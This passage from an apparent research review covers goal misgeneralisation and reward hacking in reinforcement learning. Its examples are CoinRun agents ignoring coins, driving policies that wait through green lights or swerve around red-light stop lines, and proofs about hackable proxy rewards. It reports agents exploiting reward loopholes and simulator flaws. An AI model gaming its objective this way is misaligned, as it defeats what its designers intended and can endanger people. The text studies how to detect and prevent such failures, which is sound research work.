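A robot can also fail in a new place even when its reward was correct and the simulated physics was accurate, as with the cup robot, which always saw the mark and the red placemat together in training. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and researchers have demonstrated it mostly in small simulated worlds such as video games and mazes.

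A robot that learned the wrong goal from a correct reward can behave just like one trained on a faulty reward. For example, a robot might put a cup on a red mat because it learned the wrong goal, or because its designer mistakenly rewarded cups on red mats. Developers can tell the two apart by computing the training reward in the new conditions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a policy exploiting a faulty reward still scores highly on it, while a policy with the wrong goal scores poorly on the reward it trained on.

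| Cause of the failure | Training reward in new conditions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward | High | Competent but unwanted |
| Wrong goal | Low | Competent but unwanted |
| Broken skill | Low | Incompetent |

### A coin that was always in the same place

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal from a correct reward, using a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. The agents trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. The obstacles varied widely between levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

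The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

An agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.1 percent of 50,000 test levels. A script that only moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5 percent. The researchers suggest the small difference comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. A developer who knew only the 59.1 percent figure might have concluded that the agent was looking for coins but was not very good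 at it.

"Run to the right" and "run to the wall" both fit this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test which one the agents had learned. All 114 times that an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. PPO also trains a critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions peaked just before the wall, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. The critic had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin than the part of the network that chooses actions.

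### Wrong goal or broken skill?

In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues contrast the missed coins with a broken skill, which they produce by changing the contrast of the picture the agent receives. The difference is easy to see in a video game. For less obvious cases they propose a test that compares two explanations of the path τ that a policy took:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

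p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed rules d

An "agent" heads for some destination, with occasional random moves. A "device" follows a fixed rule that chooses each move based on what is directly in front of it. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone sees the path. If the agent explanation fits the path better than the device explanation and the reward is low, the policy has the wrong goal.

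The researchers tried the test on paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after starting somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
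| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

They scripted these paths, so the table shows that the test can separate clear cases but not how well it works on trained policies. They also acknowledge that listing and weighting the possible goals is generally hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a more practical criterion, counting a model as capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well with much less training than it would need from scratch. Engineers could briefly train the cup robot on tables where the mark is on bare wood. If the robot soon used the mark, it already had the skill and only its goal was wrong.

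### Mazes, keys and a misleading partner

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in mazes. A simulated mouse trained with cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner after the cheese had moved. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. The training reward was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape, so whether that choice is a mistake depends on which one the designers cared about.

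In a third game, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they could never use. They had learned to pursue keys, which were a useful step towards the real goal of opening chests.

Running an agent for longer can be enough to expose the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in 25-step episodes to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected it but earned no reward. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes did not do this, because its training had included time without monsters.

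The researchers' most realistic example takes place in a 3D simulated landscape, where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner often showed it the way. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though its inputs included the reward it had just received. It did far worse than a policy that moved at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which did much less damage than competently following the wrong partner.

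### Predicting the goal from the training history

Developers cannot use any of these experiments to predict which substitute goal an agent will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict it from the sequence of tasks the agent trained on.

Brown and Young trained agents to move through small mazes towards an object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each, and 96 on one object and then on another. They then placed each of the 108 agents in 276 test environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first in each of 100 attempts. They later added 190 agents, most of which had trained with an irrelevant object in the maze.

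Surprisingly, each agent's choices largely followed a single ranking of the objects. The researchers fitted one score per object for each agent, using three quarters of the pairs. The scores identified the more frequent choice in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs that had a clear favourite. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents often kept preferences from the first stage through the second. An agent that trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses hardly developed a preference for crosses, because going to red things already worked.

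The prediction method, latent policy gradients, replaces each network of 4.8 million parameters with ten adjustable numbers, w. It works as follows.

1. An object's value is v = φ · Sw, where φ marks its colour and shape. S is a table of weights, the same for all agents, that sets how quickly training changes the value of each feature and how far the change spreads to other features.
2. In a maze with objects A and B, the predicted chance of reaching A first is e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1). The 1 stands for reaching neither.
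3. For each training stage, the program adjusts w in 100 steps to raise the chance of reaching that stage's goal. A bonus for randomness, with strength τ, stops the chance from rising all the way to 1. The next stage starts from the resulting w.
4. The program compares the predictions with the real agents' choices, then adjusts S, τ and the common starting value of w to reduce the errors. This makes 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents.

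Without an irrelevant object in the maze, each stage moves w towards

w + ((1/τ − v) / |Sᵀφ|²) Sᵀφ

where v is the goal's value before the stage begins. The change stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. If an earlier stage has already made red things valuable, a red cross starts close to that limit, and little change remains for the cross shape to absorb. This accounts for the weak preference for crosses after training on red diamonds.

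The fitted numbers in the paper imply the following values for an agent that trains only on red crosses.

| Feature | Value before training | Value after training |
|---|---|---|
| Red | −1.11 | −0.19 |
| Cross | −0.27 | 1.63 |
| Blue | −0.92 | −1.05 |
| Ring | −0.92 | −1.15 |

A blue cross is then worth 0.57 and a red ring −1.34. By the formula in step 2, the agent should reach the blue cross first in 58 percent of attempts, the red ring first in 9 percent and neither in 33 percent.

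Brown and Young measured the prediction error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when predicted and observed frequencies match exactly. The middle column shows errors for training histories left out of the fitting. The last column shows how well a model fitted only to one-stage agents predicted two-stage ones.

| Method | Histories left out | Two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
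| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same method, last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The first stage clearly matters, but its place in the order adds little to predictive accuracy. On the data used for fitting, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 percent of clear cases, or 79.0 percent excluding attempts that reached neither object. The error was almost the same for held-out histories as for fitted ones, so overfitting is not a serious worry. However, the held-out agents had trained on the same few colours and shapes in the same kind of maze, and each history had only one random seed.

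The preference for shape may not carry over to other systems either. Brown and Young attribute it to the type of image network they used, but the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze chose colour over shape. An engineer would have to train many agents on known histories and then refit the method for each new kind of robot.

### Practising where the policy falls furthest short

Developers who cannot predict the wrong goal can still try to include training situations that rule it out, but ordinary randomisation may produce too few of these. Suppose the mark is off the mat on 5 of every 1,000 practice tables. A robot that always uses the mat succeeds on 99.5 percent of them, and training may never correct its failures on the rest.

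Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose choosing the practice situations by regret:

regret = best possible return in a situation − the policy's return there

The mat-seeking robot has a regret of 0 on 995 tables and 1 on the other five, where using the mat earns nothing. Its average regret is only 0.005, but a program that searches for high regret will keep selecting those five tables. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret.

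The paper proves two results, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. First, suppose that a share α of the training situations distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one, and that training stops within ε of the best average return. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still meet that standard. Second, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible loses at most ε on any mixture of the situations available in training, because average regret can't exceed the worst regret. The second result assumes that the policy can observe which situation it is in.

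The researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds: a maze with cheese usually in a corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. Agents trained with plain randomisation learned the wrong goal unless the right and wrong goals called for different behaviour in about 10 percent of levels, or about 1 percent in the dish maze. One regret-based method stored the highest-regret levels and replayed them. Another, ACCEL, also made small edits to the stored levels. In the corner maze, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal when the goals differed in this way in only 1 percent of levels.

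The best results depended on knowing the highest possible return in each level, which the researchers calculated with an exact solver. This is realistic in a grid maze but much less so in a kitchen. With the exact values, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the goals. Without them, ACCEL estimated the highest possible return from the best the agent had achieved in that level. This estimate was unreliable in keys and chests, because agents seldom achieved a high return by chance when chests were scarce, and ACCEL then did worse than plain randomisation.

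If no training level distinguished between the goals, replaying levels could not help. ACCEL could still succeed if its edits could create levels that did.

The method also requires a correct reward in the rare situations it selects, which is a demanding requirement for robots. If a success checker can be fooled on one unusual table, the best possible return there includes reward earned by fooling it. A robot that attempts the task as intended but fails there has high regret, so training will concentrate on that table and may teach the exploit. An error in the simulated physics could have the same effect.

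### Checking the goal before and during use

Another approach is to read the policy, which is easier if it is a decision tree (a short list of if-then tests) rather than a neural network. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, which trains such a tree directly by reinforcement learning. Earlier methods often trained a network and then approximated it with a tree, but the tree might behave differently from the network.

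In one grid world, an agent had to get past lava to a goal that was always in the top right corner. The trained policy, a decision tree, succeeded every time, but its tests amounted to following the wall and avoiding lava, and none directed the agent to the goal. The researchers could see this in the tree before they changed the level, and when they moved the goal or the lava, the agent got stuck. Neural networks had the same fault, but the researchers could find it only by running them on new levels. After training with random layouts, the tree contained tests for the goal and solved the new levels.

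This method works best with simple inputs. In the grid world, each test concerned one square near the agent. Marton (2026) notes in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that tree-based models struggle with complex inputs such as images, so the method does not yet suit a robot that works from a camera.

A person can also specify the intended goal after training. Armstrong and colleagues' program, ACE, used unlabelled pictures from new CoinRun levels to build two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person would need to choose between them only once, by comparing two pictures. After further training on the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels, up from 59.1 percent. Training on the average of the two rewards, which required no human choice, raised the figure to 65.4 percent. The algorithm is proprietary,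 and this test covers only one game.

Alternatively, the agent can ask a supervisor for help while it works. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) reports that this reduces the problem, but that with current methods the agent often asks only after it has made a mistake, which may be too late if the mistake breaks a glass.

### Does a reactive controller have a goal?

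The wall-following tree raises doubt about whether these agents learn goals at all. It reacts to the squares around it, which seems too simple to call pursuing a goal. The CoinRun agents had no memory, and a script that jumps at random while moving right collected almost as many coins, so they too may have had only habits that happened to end at the coin. With the permeable wall, the critic's predictions favoured one place while the agent's movements led to another, which adds to the doubt.

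Shah and colleagues say that a policy has a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well. This definition avoids the problem because it doesn't require an internal goal or a desire. A goal in this sense is a summary of behaviour, and it is useful if it predicts what the policy will do next. "Follow the partner" correctly predicts that the agent will follow a bad partner into penalties. "Reach the corner" is a poor predictor of the wall-follower's behaviour, because that agent gets stuck when the layout changes. By the tests described above, its failure looks more like a broken skill than a wrong goal, even though the paper presents it as goal misgeneralisation.

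The choice of word matters more for judging the danger than for choosing a remedy, since varied training helped in both cases. A cup robot that repeats a fixed arm movement will miss when the table moves, while a robot that seeks red mats could carry a full cup across the room to reach one.

### No demonstration found on a physical robot

A search found no demonstration of goal misgeneralisation from a correct reward on a physical robot or in a realistic household simulator. The closest robotic evidence may be the LIBERO-Plus result described earlier, in which simulated arms usually fetched the original grocery item even after the instruction was changed to name a different one. The models controlling the arms learned mainly by copying demonstrations, and the benchmark was not designed to distinguish a wrong goal from a failure to use the instruction.

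The experiments in games also give little evidence of how common the problem would be in robots, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it. They suggest varying features that stayed fixed in training, which for a robot could start with the placemat, and counting how often a wrong goal appears.

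## Reward design for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars share public roads with people, so a flawed training reward could hurt someone who has no part in the experiment. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning. They estimated returns for nine of the rewards, and seven gave more points for crashing halfway to the destination than for staying parked.

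### Eight checks on a reward

The review proposes eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning sign.

| Check | What to look for | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Points for a way of driving, not for its outcome | Clearly present in 13 of 19 |
| Order of preference | A worse trip earns more than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
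| Risk tolerance | Driving earns more than parking despite frequent crashes | Both of the other 2 |
| Loopholes | Training produces bad behaviour that the reward encourages | One mild case |
| Missing outcomes | No term for something important, such as passengers' comfort | Not counted |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial and error | Designers adjust the reward until the policy looks right | All 8 teams that described their process |
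| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward or training set-up | 9 of 10 papers |

Reward shaping can speed up learning, but it can also discourage good driving. For example, one paper's penalty for changing lanes would also apply to a car that moved over to avoid an erratic pedestrian. In a mild case, a racing car stayed in the middle of the track because its reward encouraged it to, and so missed the fastest line.

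Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes, and they suspect that designers had already removed them by trial and error. They warn that this process can fit a reward too closely to the conditions it was tested in, and designers then use the reward in untested conditions.

### How often may the car crash?

The risk-tolerance check compares three trips. Let S be the return for a safe trip, I the return for staying parked and C the return for crashing halfway. Driving and parking earn the same on average when

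safe trips per crash = (I − C) / (S − I)

In 2018, Isele and colleagues trained a simulated car to cross an intersection. The car received 1 point for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Under this reward, a policy that crashes rarely enough scores better than a parked car.

| Trip | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely in 4 seconds | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
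| Stays parked until the 20-second limit | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |

The result is 9.1/1.8, or about five safe crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so a car that crashed every 110 metres would score as well as one that never moved. If the time limit were 60 seconds, the parked car would lose 3 points, and a car that crashed every 47 metres would match its score.

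The other reward that passed the order-of-preference check breaks even at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that. For the intersection reward to break even at the drunk teenagers' crash rate, its crash penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10.

Under the seven rewards that failed the earlier check, staying parked never scores better than driving, however often the car crashes. The original paper on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, used a reward that gave 1 point per metre of progress and subtracted only 0.00002 for completely destroying the car. Crashing halfway through a one-kilometre trip earned about 501 points, while staying parked earned none. One of the seven rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The estimates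 also assume particular speeds and trip lengths, but the differences in score are too large for modest changes in those assumptions to alter the result.

A car that is just starting to learn crashes so often that, if the penalties are heavy, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a competent policy or raising the penalty gradually as the car improves, but they did not test either idea.

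### Waiting at green lights

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a clearer loophole in the reward of Roach, an earlier CARLA planner. At every time step, Roach's reward gives points for matching a speed, position and heading set by hand-written rules. The rules set the speed to zero at a red light, so a stationary car earns the full speed reward. Lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, and some policies learned to wait through the green light and collect more points during the next red one. This behavior eventually disappeared in many training runs, but the finished policies still slowed down as they approached green lights.

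The car did worse when trained on larger batches of experience. On many routes it did not drive at all, because standing still earned a good reward for position and heading. Driving well would have earned more, so the training algorithm was at fault as well as the reward.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the reward with

reward = progress × penalties − T

Progress is the percentage of the route the car completes in one time step. Each penalty is a factor between 0 and 1 for a lesser offence, such as speeding. A serious offence ends the attempt, and T subtracts 1 more point for a collision or a red-light violation. A route is worth at most 100 points, so the car gains nothing by waiting.

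The table shows CARLA's driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each offence. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Reward | Batches of 256 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With 300 million practice steps and still larger batches, CaRL scored 64. A rule-based planner that knew in advance which hazards were coming scored 73. CaRL also did well in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded drives. It scored 91.3 when the other cars did not react to it and 90.6 when they did, while an imitation-trained planner fell from 89.6 to 82.7. But Jaeger and colleagues did not test CaRL on a real car or in towns it had not trained in.

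CaRL's reward would still fail the order-of-preference check, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points and a parked car earns none. A car trained on this reward can still learn to drive carefully, since finishing the route earns 100 points, and CaRL hit other vehicles about a seventh as often as Roach did. The small crash penalty matters more when the car cannot drive safely, for example in thick fog, because the reward gives it little reason to stay put.

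### When the benchmark score becomes the reward

Some recent planners train directly on the score that researchers use to compare them. In the NAVSIM benchmark, a planner proposes a path for the next four seconds and receives

score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

Here NC is 0 if the car causes a collision, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress, TTC measures the time left before a possible collision, and C measures comfort. *FactorDrive* (2026) adds this score to a reward for staying close to a recorded path. According to *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), the planners ReCogDrive and NoRD also use the score as a reward.

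The risk-tolerance check also applies here. Under the formula, a car that safely stays put scores 7/12, a perfect drive scores 1, and a crash scores 0. A planner that drove perfectly in seven of twelve scenes and crashed in the rest would tie with one that never moved. Another planner, Qwen-Drive, uses a weight of 6 for progress and 4 for time to collision. With the same collision rule, a planner scored on that part of its reward could crash in half of the scenes, drive perfectly in the rest, and still tie with one that never moved.

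The test is also lenient. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, and that the planner proposes only one path per scene. The planner therefore never has to recover from its own mistakes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) explains that a newer version of the score does not penalize a violation if the human driver in the recording committed it too.

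A planner's high score on ordinary scenes is weak evidence that it will handle difficult ones. The planner in *CLOVER* (2026) scored 90.4 on NAVSIM's standard scenes under the newer scoring rules, but 48.3 on a harder set. Harder scenes would lower any planner's score, so the drop does not prove that CLOVER exploited the benchmark. Results on the harder set still matter when choosing between planners. The planner in *TerraTransfer++* (2026), trained without human demonstrations, beat CLOVER by only 1 point on the standard scenes under the original rules (95.5 against 94.5), but by 11 points on the harder set.

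### Gigaflow and 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

The strongest evidence that a lenient reward can produce careful driving comes from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, a 2025 Apple paper by Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues. They trained a policy by self-play in a fast simulator called Gigaflow, where the same policy controlled every vehicle and learned from all their experiences. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days, without any recordings of human drivers.

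The researchers then tested this policy on three benchmarks without further training. One was Waymax, a simulator based on drives recorded by the self-driving company Waymo.

| Benchmark | Best earlier score | Gigaflow | Maps used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 88.3 | 94.7 | Yes, in altered forms |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 | No |
| Waymax | At most 94.3 | 99.2 | No |

nuPlan and Waymax are therefore the real tests of the policy on unseen roads. The team devised the overall Waymax score itself, but the policy also had far fewer collisions there than earlier systems. The nuPlan score does not penalize running a red light and strongly rewards progress, so running one can raise the score.

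Gigaflow's reward has nine terms, including small ones for staying in lane and keeping moving, so it is simple mainly compared with other driving rewards. Its penalty for crashing is also mild. Suppose a trip has three waypoints and a destination, each worth 1 point. At the most cautious setting, a collision at 10 metres per second loses 4 points. Ignoring the small terms, a safe trip earns 4 points, staying parked earns 0 and crashing halfway earns −2, so driving earns as much on average as staying parked even if two trips in three end in a crash. Yet at that setting the trained policy averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Avoiding a collision still earned more than having one, and the policy had enough practice to learn to avoid almost all crashes.

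That distance is not comparable with human driving records because the policy drove among copies of itself, all set to drive cautiously, in a simulation without the random disturbances used in training.

Several features of the training may explain how well the policy coped with new roads.

- Each simulated driver had its own reward weights, hidden from the others, so the policy had to cope with cautious drivers, aggressive ones and a few willing to drive against traffic.
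- Up to 5 percent of drivers sometimes failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10 percent braked without warning.
- Vehicle sizes, steering response and traffic-light timings varied. No red light lasted more than 10 seconds, which removed much of the temptation to run it.
- The team repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of their crashes and fixed the simulator bugs responsible.
- The program discarded about 80 percent of the experience, keeping the moments when an action turned out clearly better or worse than expected.

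Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the last of these in shorter training runs. Without it, the policy did worse on one CARLA benchmark and failed to reach up to 5 percent of its goals in time. Self-play may matter less than the paper's title suggests. *DriveZero* (2026) found that self-play had no consistent advantage over training a single car in mixed traffic, even after twice as many updates. However, its self-play involved at most ten other copies of the policy, compared with up to 150 vehicles in Gigaflow.

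### A way round the red light

A similar reward went wrong in a partial replication, *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), which trained policies on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where the researchers hope to deploy them. In early experiments, the cars exploited the simulator by taking sharp curves at impossible speeds, much as the indoor robots did by sliding along walls. Limiting the tyres' grip fixed the problem.

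The cars lost points for crossing a stop line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the line. The researchers inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed 16 percent to this reward hack. Most of the others occurred because CARLA's definition of a violation also includes a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection when the light changes. A further penalty for driving through the intersection on red should close the loophole, but the researchers have not tested one.

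Gigaflow's policy ran very few red lights, although its penalty for running them was similar and its red lights were just as short. Sisask and colleagues do not explain the difference. Their policy scored 29 on a set of CARLA routes where Gigaflow scored 93, but it had a tenth as many parameters and far less training, none of it on CARLA's maps. No experiment has tested these possible causes separately.

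In CARLA, Sisask and colleagues' policy avoided hitting vehicles and pedestrians about as well as Gigaflow's, but in Waymax it collided in 2.2 percent of drives, compared with 0.43 percent for Gigaflow's. It also didn't reliably follow traffic rules that its reward left out. In 63 staged encounters at stop lines, the car on the main road gave way to the car on the side road 59 percent of the time, and hiding the stop lines changed the outcome only once. No cars collided, but both cars in each encounter ran the same policy, and a human driver might not give way so readily. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, warn that pure self-play can produce "alien driving conventions incompatible with people". At crosswalks, Sisask and colleagues' policy stopped for 39 percent of waiting pedestrians and drove in front of 15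 percent of pedestrians who were already crossing.

### What crash records can show

None of these studies traces a crash on a public road to a training reward, and public records are unlikely to settle whether a reward has ever caused one. California requires companies to report every collision, along with the distance their cars drive per disengagement, which is when the self-driving mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. These figures don't show what reward the software was trained on, or whether it was trained with reinforcement learning. They are also imperfect measures of safety. Knox and colleagues note that a safety driver who takes over early can worsen the distance per disengagement while improving the distance per collision.

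If a self-driving car stops at a green light and another car hits it from behind, the cause of the stop could be a reward like Roach's, a camera that misread the light, an error in the map or a hand-written rule. To establish reward hacking, investigators would need the training reward and enough data to reconstruct the trip. They could then calculate the return for the trip with and without the stop. If the return was higher with the stop, the reward probably encouraged stopping.

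## What theory says about optimising a proxy reward

Knox and colleagues objected to driving rewards that gave more points for a worse trip. Skalse and colleagues built a general theory of reward hacking on the same kind of ranking error. They call two rewards, R₁ and R₂, hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

J_A(R₁) > J_B(R₁) but J_A(R₂) < J_B(R₂)

If no such policies exist, the rewards are unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy score can never lower the true one.

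### A robot that cleans three rooms

Their example is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The table lists the points for each room in that order.

| True reward | Proxy | Hackable? | A pair that the proxy ranks wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
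| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom above kitchen alone |

A proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is safe because the kitchen is worth no more than either other room, but one that leaves out both the bedroom and the kitchen is unsafe because together they are worth more than the attic.

This safety depends on the robot either always cleaning a room or never cleaning it. If it can also decide at random, one robot might always clean the kitchen while another cleans only the attic, one day in ten. The proxy that ignores the kitchen ranks the second robot higher, by 0.1 points to 0, although its true score is lower, 0.1 against 1.

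### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can act at random, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Neither exception helps a designer much, because a proxy with the same ranking is as hard to find as the true reward, and a robot can't learn anything from a constant reward.

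A policy's expected return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that state multiplied by how often the policy does so. Each reward therefore defines a direction in which behaviour improves. Unless the true and proxy rewards define the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. This also holds among policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because small changes are still possible within those sets.

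With a finite list of policies, however, such as ten saved versions from a training run, any true reward usually has a proxy that ranks the policies differently but never puts a worse one above a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, a condition missing from the original theorem. With only two policies, for example, two rewards that each rank one above the other must either agree or conflict. The theorem guarantees only that a safe proxy exists, and the designer may have written a different one.

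Calling a proxy "hackable" is a weak criticism, however, because a single misranked pair of policies is enough, even if the difference is tiny, and training may never find it. The definition also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true score, which training is unlikely to discover. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict.

### Proxies that stop tracking the true reward

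*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a less strict definition, which starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward (r > 0) over the states and actions the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

In the traffic example, the true objective is short journeys and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a policy trained to maximise average speed blocks the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps never reach their destinations.

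They also prove a lower limit on the change in true reward:

(J(π, R) − J(π_base, R)) / σ_R ≥ (1/r) × [(J(π, R̃) − J(π_base, R̃)) / σ_R̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here R is the true reward, R̃ is the proxy, and each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. The term χ² measures how far the new policy π has moved from the states and actions that the base policy visits. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of

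(new policy's visit frequency / base policy's visit frequency) − 1

The proof starts by standardising both rewards and subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder is uncorrelated with the true reward and has variance 1 − r². Changing which states the robot visits can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so any proxy gain beyond that must come from a higher true reward.

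Suppose r is 0.8, √χ² is 0.5 and the proxy has risen by 0.4 standard deviations. The true reward must then have risen by at least (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8, or 0.125 standard deviations. If the policy had moved twice as far for the same proxy gain, making √χ² equal to 1, the lower bound would be −0.25, so the true reward could have risen or fallen. The best guarantee obtainable at a given distance rises with r, even though the formula divides by r.

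### Penalising where the robot goes

The formula suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty for visiting unusual states. A common alternative penalises only unusual actions, but small differences in action can add up. A wheeled robot that turns one degree further left than the base policy at every step will be facing 90 degrees away from the base policy's heading after 90 steps. In Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation of a diabetes patient, giving slightly less insulin each time moved blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can give a guarantee like theirs. RL-Co's imitation term constrains actions, so it doesn't have this guarantee.

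They estimate the penalty by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. The table gives median true reward over five training runs in four simulated tasks. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
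| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, penalty on states and actions visited | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Penalising visits to unusual states and actions prevented hacking in all four tasks, although it achieved little of the possible improvement in the pandemic task. One version of the method, penalising states alone, scored −2.18 in traffic, which is worse than penalising actions. The figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, which a developer would struggle to identify without being able to measure the true reward. None of the tasks involved a physical robot.

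Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. This gives a tighter limit, which guarantees an improvement of 0.14 rather than 0.125 in the example above. Their method optimises worst-case returns, and its policies had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' in five simulated environments. Neither guarantee covers states that the base policy never visits, because a correlation measured elsewhere places no limit on the true reward there. A robot may have to enter such states to improve, as when the arm trained to lift a can learned to push it.

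Developers can also stop training before optimising the proxy starts to lower the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a stopping rule based on the largest possible angle between the two rewards' directions. In its experiments, the rule always prevented the true reward from falling, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

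### Sudden changes as agents become more capable

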